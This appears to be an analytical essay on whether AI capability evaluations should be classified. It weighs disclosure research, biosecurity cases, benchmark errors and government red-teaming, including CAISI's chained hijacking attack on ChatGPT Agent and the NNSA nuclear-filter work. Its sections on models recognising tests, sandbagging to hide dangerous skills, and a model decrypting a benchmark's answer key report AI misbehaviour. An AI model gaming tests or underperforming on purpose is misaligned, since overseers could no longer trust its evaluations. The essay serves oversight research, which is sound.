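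Attackers can also learn by trying. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. It may catch the first trespasser, but one who survives will avoid it next time and may tell friends where it is. A hidden camera stays useful longer because a trespasser can walk past it many times without noticing. Secrecy is therefore weakest when attackers can easily make repeated attempts and see the result of each one.

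Anyone with an account can test a public AI model's safeguards by trying one prompt after another, so a method of getting round them may not stay secret for long. If a developer's monitoring flags suspicious accounts without alerting their owners, attackers learn little about its rules from ordinary use, so a finding about what the monitoring misses is worth withholding for longer.

In a 2004 message to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire disagreed with Dave Aitel about how freely attackers can make these attempts. Aitel held that attackers can run any program as often as they need to. Swire replied that they cannot always do so when the program is running on someone else's system. A developer that hosts its own model can limit or close accounts, so attackers risk losing some or all of their access with each attempt. Aitel is right about open-weight models, because an attacker can run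 them privately for as long as necessary. In a reply on Adam Shostack's blog, Swire accepted that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt.

Withholding a finding about a model protects defenders most while the model is unreleased. The protection weakens when the developer releases the model, and again when an open-weight model matches its capabilities.

The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long keeping a finding about a capability secret can help defenders. The lag in one dangerous skill may differ from the lag in general ability, so evaluators would have to measure it separately for hacking and biology. A flaw in a particular program can stay secret for longer, because attackers with an equally capable model would still have to use it to examine that program.

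### Whether the people who know can act

Secrecy gives defenders time, which helps only if they use it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a defence exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Software usually does well on both counts. Its makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it automatically.

Other flaws are much harder to repair. In 2003 a security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from any ordinary key that fits one of its locks. There was no simple fix short of replacing the locks in each building. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Such knowledge helps attackers almost exclusively, however many defenders receive it.

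Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse will often be harder to defend against than software flaws because it exploits ordinary social habits. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. A public warning might make people more careful, but it would also make them suspicious of genuine calls.

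The developer can act alone on some AI findings. If evaluators get round a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can retrain the model or change its filters for every user at once. It has no such control over the hospital software. An opinion article in SecurityWeek argues against delays in disclosure but accepts a short delay for hosted products, because their users have no patch to install.

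People who argue for secrecy usually cite biology, because scientists may need years to develop a vaccine or drug and for some viruses have never succeeded. But the three cases that Lewis and colleagues examine do not all support secrecy. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a gene to mousepox produced a virus that killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could do the same to smallpox, while other experts thought the paper was useful because it prompted work on drugs that would help where a vaccine failed. Ten years later, two laboratories made a bird flu virus, H5N1, spread between mammals. Some people opposed publishing the details because they feared someone would use them to make a weapon, but supporters answered that health agencies needed to know which mutations to watch for in wild birds, since H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections.

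In the third case, secrecy probably delayed the defence. In 2013, scientists reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed, but this also kept most other laboratories from working on one. Secrecy also helped to preserve a false alarm until other laboratories eventually received the bacteria and their tests contradicted the claim about the antitoxins.

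Lewis and colleagues judge these cases by how bad the worst outcome could be and how much the information adds to what an attacker already has. The toxin might have become a weapon of terror, but it would be hard to spread over a large population, and the need for rapid research favoured at least limited disclosure. A vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so they set a higher bar for publishing the mousepox work. On this view, a single secrecy rule for all "biological" capabilities would be too broad, because a model's ability to identify a toxin calls for different treatment from its ability to help someone make a contagious virus.

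Secrecy can be worthwhile even when the people who know about a finding can't act on it. If nobody else could build a defence either, withholding the finding does not hurt defenders and still delays attackers. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how much more a wider audience could do. A wider audience could do a great deal about a flaw in widely used software, but perhaps very little about a method of making an untreatable virus.

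Each person told about a finding could leak it or have it stolen. Even a successful repair gives attackers information, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Bostrom suggests that military technology may leak faster as a country's lead over its rivals grows. If the same is true of AI, secrets about the most advanced models would be the hardest to keep.

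### What happens when people disclose software flaws

Software is the only field where researchers have measured the effects of disclosure on both attackers and defenders. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) examined whether software makers repair a flaw sooner once it is public. They combined records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, an American centre that receives reports of flaws and contacts the makers. Disclosure made a maker 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

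A later version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, reports the same effect as a rate. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Makers also patched severe flaws faster. They were slower when CERT/CC had not handled the flaw, and Arora and colleagues suggest that the centre's contacts and technical analysis may have helped. If so, a trusted go-between can speed up repair without telling the public.

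These numbers may be outdated or biased. Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted the researchers' data, dates the flaws to 2001–2003, and companies now distribute updates differently. The disclosed flaws were not a random sample, so they may have differed from the undisclosed ones in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because a software maker has more reason to fix a flaw quickly when its customers know about it.

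Immediate public disclosure can speed up attackers too. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that the finder made public at once with flaws disclosed in a limited or coordinated way. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and tells everyone else after a repair or a deadline. The researchers used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary for the London School of Economics. After immediate public disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of their potential targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher.

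This is good evidence for giving a head start to the people who can repair a flaw, but weaker evidence for permanent secrecy, because the flaws in both groups eventually became public. The researchers warn that without public pressure a maker may not see the urgency. Classifying a finding with no deadline removes the pressure that a deadline would partly supply.

The head start may matter more now than it did then. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) cites figures from Rapid7, a company that sells security services, showing that the average time before attackers exploited a flaw fell from 61 days to 28.5. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. If these figures are typical, users have about half as long as before to install a patch.

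### A race between repair and attack

A simple model shows how these effects combine. Suppose that repair comes at a constant rate *f* and that attackers learn the finding at a constant rate *a*, both per month. A rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two months. The chance that neither event has happened by time *t* is e^(−(*f*+*a*)*t*). Multiplying this by *f* and adding up over all possible times gives the probability that repair comes first:

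P(repair first) = *f* / (*f* + *a*)

The rates in the following table are invented for illustration. The first three rows describe a flaw that someone can fix, and the last two describe a biological method that has no ready countermeasure.

| Finding | Who is told | *f* | *a* | Repair comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixable flaw | Developer only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| Fixable flaw | 100 partners | 2 | 0.2 | 91% |
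| Fixable flaw | Everyone | 2.5 | 2 | 56% |
| Biological method | A few insiders | 0.05 | 0.1 | 33% |
| Biological method | Everyone | 0.06 | 2 | 3% |

The odds depend only on the ratio of the repair rate to the attackers' rate, so telling more people helps if it speeds up repair by a larger factor than it speeds up attackers. In the table, telling 100 partners improves the odds because repair becomes four times as fast and attackers only twice as fast. The odds worsen if everyone is told, since repair becomes five times as fast but attackers twenty times as fast. If publication sped up AI repairs by a factor of about two and a half, as it did for the software makers, it would improve the odds only if it sped up attackers by a smaller factor.

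The advantage of telling partners also depends on how well they keep the secret. If leaks raised *a* from 0.2 to 0.4, the partners' chance would drop to 83%, the same as the developer's alone. The developer's figure assumes that it can make the repair. If the flaw is in another company's software and nobody tells that company, *f* is close to zero and attackers will almost certainly win in the end.

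The 2017 studies of rediscovery suggest much lower values of *a* than the table uses. RAND's estimate corresponds to a monthly rate of about 0.005, and the top of Herr and his co-authors' range corresponds to about 0.02. If *a* is 0.02, a developer that repairs at a rate of 0.5 would win 96% of the time. The table's value of 0.1 allows for leaks and for attackers with AI tools, but nobody has measured how much these raise *a*.

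Open-weight models add a deadline. Suppose that one gives every attacker the same knowledge after a fixed number of months, whatever the evaluator does. The formula then becomes

P(repair first) = *f* / (*f* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*f*+*a*)*L*)),

where *L* is the lag in months. With a lag of three months, the developer's chance of repairing the flaw first falls from 83% to 70%. The partners' chance stays at about 91%, because they have nearly always finished by then. Insiders working secretly on the biological method would have only a 28% chance even with a lag of a year. A short lag therefore strengthens the case for telling more of the people who can make repairs.

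Insiders will probably lose the biological race whether the method is secret or public, but secrecy still delays attackers. At the invented rates, attackers learn the method after an average of ten months if it is secret and two weeks if it is public. Health agencies could use the extra months to build up monitoring and stocks of equipment, even without a cure. For the fixable flaw, most of the benefit comes from repairing it, so a long delay helps much less if nobody uses it to make the repair.

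The chance of winning also leaves out what happens after a loss. When attackers learn of a flaw first, it stays open until someone repairs it. In the table's example, this leaves the flaw exposed for ten days on average if only the developer knows, and for about five if everyone does. The public loses the race more often but then repairs the flaw much faster. The ten days may still do less damage, because under secrecy perhaps only one group of attackers knows of the flaw, while publication informs every attacker at once. The partners do best on exposure time too, at less than two days on average.

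### What the race leaves out

In the model, both rates are fixed for a given audience, but people change their behaviour when they know who else has the finding. A software maker that expects the finder to publish in 90 days may start the repair at once, so the threat of disclosure can raise *f* while the finding is still secret. Attackers may also give up on a method if they learn that defenders are ready for it. Swire includes this deterrence among the ways disclosure can help security. It works only if the defence is good, since announcing a weak one would encourage attackers.

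A wrong finding would invalidate the calculation, as the botulinum case shows. The developer might spend two months repairing something harmless, or everyone might ignore a real danger that the evaluators had missed. Outsiders are more likely to discover such mistakes if they can see the evidence, but the model does not include this benefit of publication.

A fix may be incomplete or take time to reach everyone who needs it. A new filter may stop only some attempts at misuse, and a patch doesn't protect a hospital until the hospital installs it. Installation delays are especially important when a finding is disclosed soon after the patch, because attackers can read the details while many users are still vulnerable.

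The organisation that has the finding is usually the one that estimates the formula's rates. Swire argued in 2001 that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to keep more secret than is good for society, because they face no competitive pressure to disclose. He also doubted that security clearances and classification, which suit military secrets, generally suit civilian computer security. An agency in this position might exaggerate how much attackers would learn from publication and overlook how much faster outsiders could make repairs. If its estimates for the fixable flaw were skewed far enough towards secrecy, the formula would favour telling nobody, and no outsider would have the information to correct the estimates.

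## What secrecy does to the quality of an evaluation

Secrecy gives evaluators better test material and better access to models, but it also excludes most of the people who might notice a mistake. It harms some findings more than others, because outsiders have more reason to believe a secret warning than a secret all-clear.

### What secrecy adds to a test

A good test of weapons knowledge asks about the steps where people trying to build a weapon get stuck. For nuclear weapons, many of those steps are classified. A company that wrote its own questions would have to guess at them, and its graders might not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Anthropic could avoid this problem by working with the US nuclear security agency, and the partnership also produced a filter for nuclear questions.

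Secret knowledge is useful for tests of hacking too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators can rule out misuse only if they are better than the likely attackers at drawing dangerous abilities out of a model. They can probably outdo amateurs, but it is much harder to know whether they can outdo a hostile state, because information about what the best state hackers can do is classified. The NSA knows far more about this than a company does.

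Evaluators can also have tools that attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model or the freedom to train a model on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluators lose most of this advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. But evaluators can get access to these tools without classification, as CAISI did before the executive order.

### Fewer people to catch mistakes

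Classifying an evaluation limits how many people can work on it. Evaluators need a security clearance as well as skill in hacking and in getting the most out of a language model. Clearances generally go only to American citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that even a model's own developers may not learn the results if they have no clearance. Those developers know which prompts and tools suit their model, but they cannot use that knowledge to improve the evaluation if they are not allowed to see it.

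An outside evaluator can find improvements that a developer's own evaluation did not show, as happened in 2025 with OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI's report on o3 included the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to solve problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they have to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version had reached its ceiling and hidden the improvement.

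Readers could spot the problem because OpenAI had published the scores and the format of the questions. If the scores had been classified, officials might have kept believing that the new model was no better at virology than the old one.

Outsiders can also interpret scores they did not produce. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other papers. The model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

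Published evaluations are often hard to check too. Reed and colleagues compared three unusually detailed developer reports with the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. None gave an example question, full details of the elicitation, or a concrete result that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for instance, gave a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recall of facts. When an agency classifies a test, outsiders therefore lose less than they would if companies routinely published everything needed to check their tests.

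Mistakes in a secret test can also last a long time. The person who wrote a question may know that its official answer is doubtful and then change jobs, leaving a successor with a scoring program that seems to work. If the test is public, any user who gets a strange result can look at the question. At the NSA, which both applies the benchmarks and helps write them, a correction would probably have to come from a colleague.

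### Why a secret warning is more believable than a secret all-clear

If a model breaks into a computer during an evaluation, that proves it can, however skilled the evaluators were, and anyone who sees the attack can run it again. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have used the wrong prompts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do.

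OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a hacking test called CyberSecEval 2. Buffer overflows are flaws in which a program writes more data than it has set aside space for. A team called Project Naptime later gave the same model better software, and it exploited 71% of the overflows at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Someone who had seen only the original score would have thought the model nearly harmless in this respect. Project Naptime could show otherwise because the test's creators had published it.

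A short calculation shows how much more a negative result depends on elicitation. Suppose that, before the test, the probability that a model has a dangerous ability is *p*. If it has the ability, the evaluators draw it out with probability *e*. If it does not, they report the ability by mistake with probability *m*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability becomes

after a positive result: *pe* / (*pe* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

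after a negative result: *p*(1 − *e*) / (*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*))

This example uses invented values of 50% for *p* and 1% for *m*. With excellent elicitation (*e* = 90%), a positive result raises the probability to 99% and a negative result lowers it to 9%. With poor elicitation (*e* = 30%), a positive result still raises it to 97%, but a negative result lowers it only to 41%. An outsider who cannot inspect the elicitation therefore knows roughly what to believe after a positive result, but not after a negative one.

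The calculation assumes that false alarms are rare. This is reasonable for hacking, where the model either gets into the target or doesn't, but a biological protocol can look convincing and still fail in the laboratory. If *m* were 20%, a positive result from the poor evaluators would raise the probability only to 60%.

A demonstration also proves nothing to people who have not seen it. They hear only a claim from an agency that may want a larger budget or more authority. But the agency can support a warning by showing a few trusted experts one working attack. To support an all-clear, it would have to show them everything the evaluators tried, and the experts could still think of something else to try.

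The public usually has less information than those experts would. *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work on government secrecy, describes officials who claim inside knowledge and ask citizens, and even most of Congress, to trust that anyone who knew the secret would agree with them. It warns that such limits on debate can damage a government's credibility, and mentions unnecessary secrecy about fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s. If officials announced that a new model had passed a classified hacking test, a hospital would have little reason to delay its own preparations.

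### Two audits of ordinary tests

Outsiders cannot count the errors in classified AI tests. But the organisations behind two well-known tests of ordinary skills, one public and one mostly private, have recently checked those two tests for errors.

SWE-bench Verified is a public evaluation that gives a model real problems from open-source software and uses automatic checks to decide whether its repairs work. It is OpenAI's revision of SWE-bench, which other researchers released in 2023. OpenAI found that some of the original checks rejected correct repairs, so it had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each. In August 2024 it published a selection of 500.

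OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the selection still contained many errors. For a new audit, OpenAI chose 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. The engineers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test required a function name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

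FrontierMath is a mostly private test made up of very hard mathematics problems, only 12 of which have been published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The wiki systems-analysis.ru dates the completion of the original problem sets to February and June 2025. In May 2026 Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems, and Epoch released a new version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350.

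These percentages don't show which test was worse, because Epoch's figure covers a whole test, while OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, where it was most likely to find faults. The faulty problems OpenAI found make up about 16% of the full 500, but it did not audit the other 362.

The audits provide some support for secrecy. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months and still had faults when OpenAI audited it, while Epoch found the errors in FrontierMath although few outsiders could read the problems. In both cases, the organisation responsible for the test carried out the audit. AI tools may also make such audits cheaper, and an agency could run these tools on its own secure computers.

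On the other hand, OpenAI was an outsider when it cleaned up the original SWE-bench, and it could do so only because the problems were public. FrontierMath's errors survived for about a year or more in a test that few people could examine. Epoch disclosed them publicly, but an agency that found the same error rate in a classified test could correct the errors quietly or leave them in, and no outsider would know.

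Publication also makes audits easier to check. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the test, because progress on it had slowed, but anyone who doubts OpenAI's audit can read the problems. Outsiders have to trust Epoch about most of its corrections to FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so the benchmark was not private from every developer.

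The errors OpenAI found in the checks made models look less capable than they were. The errors in FrontierMath seem to have had the same effect, because correcting them raised scores across models and barely changed the rankings, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, such errors would make a dangerous model look safe.

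### Answers that models have already seen

Publication had also inflated models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorised. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its ID. OpenAI concluded that all three had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

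Material from public tests "almost inevitably" gets into training data, according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026). *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier experiments that distinguished memorising a question from using that memory to score higher. Larger models used the memory more, as did models that had seen the question more often. A leaked question may therefore distort scores more as models get larger.

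Outsiders often cannot measure the distortion. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that contamination is hardest to study in models whose developers do not disclose the training data. Researchers then have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour, and these can be weak.

Secrecy probably helps most with contamination, because evaluators can use held-out tests. The questions also have to stay private during the test, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) raises the same concern as the AI Security Institute about sending them to a model on the developer's computers. An agency that ran the model on its own isolated machines would not have to rely on guarantees that the questions aren't logged.

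Secret questions can still fail to measure a model's ability if their answers are public. GPT-5.2 solved one SWE-bench problem by recalling a detail from a program's release notes that the problem description had not mentioned. A classified hacking test that reused published software flaws would have the same weakness, even if its questions never leaked.

Evaluators can instead keep writing new questions. AntiLeakBench, for example, automatically builds them from information newer than the model's training data. This approach suits hacking better than biology, because people discover new software flaws all the time, while the hardest steps in making a virus change slowly. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so it is difficult to compare models over time, whereas a secret test can stay the same for years.

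Memorised knowledge can itself be a dangerous capability. A model that has memorised a coding exercise may still be a poor programmer, but one that has memorised how to make a toxin can help an attacker, wherever it learned the method. Contamination matters most when evaluators want to know whether a model could handle something new, such as a flaw nobody has found before.

### Models that recognise a test

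A model can also get a misleading score because it recognises the test. In an extreme case, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a public test called BrowseComp and decrypted the answers, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). Keeping the answer key offline would have prevented this. But models can often tell that they are being tested even when they cannot name the test.

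*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. The team, which included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They showed them to 12 models and asked each model a few questions, such as whether the requester already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. They then calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 50% and perfect recognition 100%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

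Secret questions probably wouldn't solve this problem. A model can notice that a request has no practical purpose, or that a wrong answer would hurt nobody, without having seen the request before. But Li and colleagues did not compare secret tests with public ones. Their collection included well-known public tests such as Cybench, which measures hacking skill, so the models may have recognised some from memory. Secrecy could prevent that kind of recognition.

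A model that recognises a dangerous-capability evaluation might deliberately do badly, which is known as sandbagging. Evaluators would then wrongly report that the model lacks the capability, and secrecy would make it harder for anyone else to catch the mistake. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. They did not study whether models act on the difference, or whether they answered honestly. A model hiding a dangerous skill might also hide that it had recognised the test.

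Confidentiality may help more by giving evaluators better access. Researchers have found internal signals of test recognition in models and changed the models' behaviour by altering those signals. Outsiders cannot do this with the leading closed models, but a developer could allow it under a confidentiality agreement. The developer could also share records of real use, which evaluators could imitate to make their tasks more convincing.

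This research also shows the value of publishing methods. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues published an earlier measurement of test recognition that used the same questions for every model. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model could work poorly on another, so the original method understated what some models could do. They also found that models consistently judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 most like real use. A collection of real conversations from several companies' models could therefore distort the comparison. Li's team could correct for both problems because they knew how Needham's team had done the work.

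### Whether secrecy corrodes institutions over time

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor who had chaired a research laboratory, argued that the disadvantages of secrecy grow from year to year. His essay *The Weapon of Openness* takes its title from a remark by the physicist Niels Bohr, who thought secrecy was the best weapon of a dictatorship and openness the best weapon of a democracy. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, also cited Bohr in support of openness (Teller (1987), in *Secrecy in Science*).

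Kantrowitz (1989) separated ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for money, politics or prestige. In an AI evaluation, a wrong answer in the scoring key would be an ordinary error, while a badly chosen threshold might be a cherished one if the head of the agency had defended it to the president. In open science, critics can attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings. Kantrowitz thought that inside a secret project, the outcome depends on who has more political strength, even if everyone argues in technical language.

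Kantrowitz believed that the abuse of secrecy gets worse as people learn from each other. Employees see colleagues use secrecy to hide a failure or defeat a rival agency without being punished, and some do the same. President Reagan's 1982 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to conceal inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. Kantrowitz read these prohibitions as a guide to how people abuse secrecy. He argued that the rules would become harder to enforce as the abuses became normal.

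Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work well for a short time. The scientific organisations the United States created at the start of the Second World War drew their staff from open institutions, and he thought those people brought standards that limited abuse. He thought an established secrecy system would have done much worse. He also did not object to hiding information such as the positions of submarines.

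Kantrowitz's main example came from the NSA. Its former director, Bobby Inman, had objected to open research on codes, partly because it might alert other countries to weaknesses in their own codes. Kantrowitz inferred that a few mathematicians working in public could find things that the best secret programmes abroad would miss. He asked whether the NSA might miss such things too. It might, but the NSA could also have been much better than its foreign rivals. The essay contains little other evidence, and Kantrowitz admitted that researchers like him have a strong bias towards openness.

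Secrecy may not lower the quality of technical work. The NSA and many defence contractors have worked in secret for decades, and it would be hard to show that they were much worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The NSA probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking ciphers, years before academics published it. Many private companies also develop products in secret and continue to do it well.

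This record does not show that secrecy was harmless. Larger budgets could have hidden a decline, and a secret organisation can reveal its successes years later while keeping its failures classified. Many secret government projects also never have to satisfy customers, as a company's product eventually does. But Kantrowitz made the stronger claim that the damage increases with time, and he did not have the evidence to establish it. The difference matters for policy because a government might reasonably accept a constant level of damage for decades but would need to end a secret programme if the damage kept growing.

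If Kantrowitz was right, the change in American AI testing was a poor choice. CAISI, a young body inside a civilian science agency, resembled his wartime organisations in some ways, but the executive order gave the leading role in the new cyber tests to an intelligence agency that has worked in secret since 1952. If the classified tests turn out to be accurate, that would count against his theory.

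The NSA will get some evidence of how accurate its evaluations are from ordinary use of the models. Once a developer releases a model, many people will try to make it do more than the evaluators managed, and some will publish their results. The evaluators could compare these results with their own and find out what they missed. They would learn less about dangerous uses, because a successful attacker has good reason to keep quiet.

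Kantrowitz proposed open research programmes that would run separately from secret ones. In the debate over Reagan's planned missile defence, for example, he would have kept the designs of decoy warheads secret while funding public research on how to tell decoys from real ones. Evaluators could similarly keep a dangerous task secret while leaving the study of elicitation and test recognition open. Li and colleagues have published their software, which works with any test built for Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free evaluation program. An agency could run it on its own secure computers to learn how easily a model recognises a classified test.

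## Whether secret findings reach the people who can act on them

An accurate finding reduces harm only if someone who can repair a safeguard or restrict a model learns enough about it to act. For three episodes between 2024 and 2026, the public record is detailed enough to trace a private finding to the people who responded to it. American nuclear weapons experts helped Anthropic build a filter without revealing their secrets. Government evaluators told OpenAI and Anthropic about weaknesses in their products, and the companies say they fixed them, in one case within a day. In June 2026, a report from Amazon led the US government to restrict two Anthropic models, although Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious.

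### From nuclear secrets to a filter

In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, began testing whether people could misuse Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to develop weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency's experts worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. This let them ask questions they could not have typed into an ordinary chatbot.

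After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

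Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of them (according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), using examples from the NNSA as a guide. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic made changes and sent the next results.

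The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and labelled the other 5.2% as harmless, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, these figures imply that nearly three quarters of the roughly 300 test prompts were harmful, leaving only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would still raise no false alarms on 80 of them about one time in five.

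Even a small rate of false alarms matters because nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot about nuclear technology has an innocent reason. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 such conversations were dangerous. A classifier that caught 94.8% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would flag nine or ten dangerous conversations and about 200 harmless ones. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of its real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

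Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, 16 months after the testing began. It published the test figures and said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters. It withheld the indicators, which could have taught a weapons builder how to avoid the filter, and did not disclose how much the models had known. Almost everything public about the project's success comes from Anthropic. Its own testers, who did not know the classifier was running, set off the one correct alarm it describes.

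### What to remove and whom to clear

The NNSA's list of indicators was specific enough to build a defence from, though it left out what the agency could not share. Anthropic's engineers needed to know what a worrying conversation looks like, but the NNSA did not have to explain why any indicator mattered. The experts who knew why could check the classifier's answers without telling the engineers.

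Government agencies can do something similar with an unclassified summary. The people who hold a classified finding write a second version without the secret parts, such as a step in a weapon's design or the source of the information. An authorised official then confirms that this version can leave the classified system. Intelligence agencies sometimes print it at the foot of the secret report, below what they call a "tear line".

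In a hacking test, evaluators could also replace the secret target with a public one. Suppose the NSA found that a model could enter a classified network through a kind of error in the login system. The evaluators could look for a public program with the same kind of error, have the model attack it, and send the developer a record of that second attack. The developer's engineers could then reproduce the attack and test a filter against it without learning anything about the classified network.

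A summary is useless if it leaves out what the reader needs, and an engineer who receives a vague one might not know what to ask for. The repeated checking that Anthropic and the NNSA did reduces this problem, because the engineers can see from each wrong label what they have misunderstood. But it is slow, and a company that submitted enough prompts could infer some of the agency's reasoning from the ones the agency marked as dangerous.

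The government can instead give security clearances to some of the developer's staff. A cleared engineer who needs the information can read the full finding in an approved room and question the evaluators about it. But background checks often take months, and many AI researchers are not American citizens. The engineer also cannot discuss the finding with uncleared colleagues or put it on the company's ordinary computer systems.

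This secrecy can undermine the repair. If a cleared engineer adds a rule to a filter and cannot explain why, a colleague may remove it a year later because it annoys honest users. A few cleared employees may therefore be most useful in helping the agency write the summary, since they know what their colleagues need to act. Executive Order 14409 gives developers no right to the results of the new American cyber tests, so they cannot insist on either arrangement for those tests.

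### Private reports to OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025, staff at CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements and could discuss complete attacks with the companies' engineers. In July, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws CAISI found that, under certain conditions, would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

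CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This was a weakness in a product's security, not a dangerous ability of the model, but it shows how quickly a private report can lead to a repair. CAISI had a working attack to hand over, and OpenAI could make the repair itself.

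Repairing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse took longer. The AI Security Institute began testing them in May and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, helpful-only models, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that bans would not interrupt the testers' work. The two teams met about once a week. The Institute's testers would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would attack it again.

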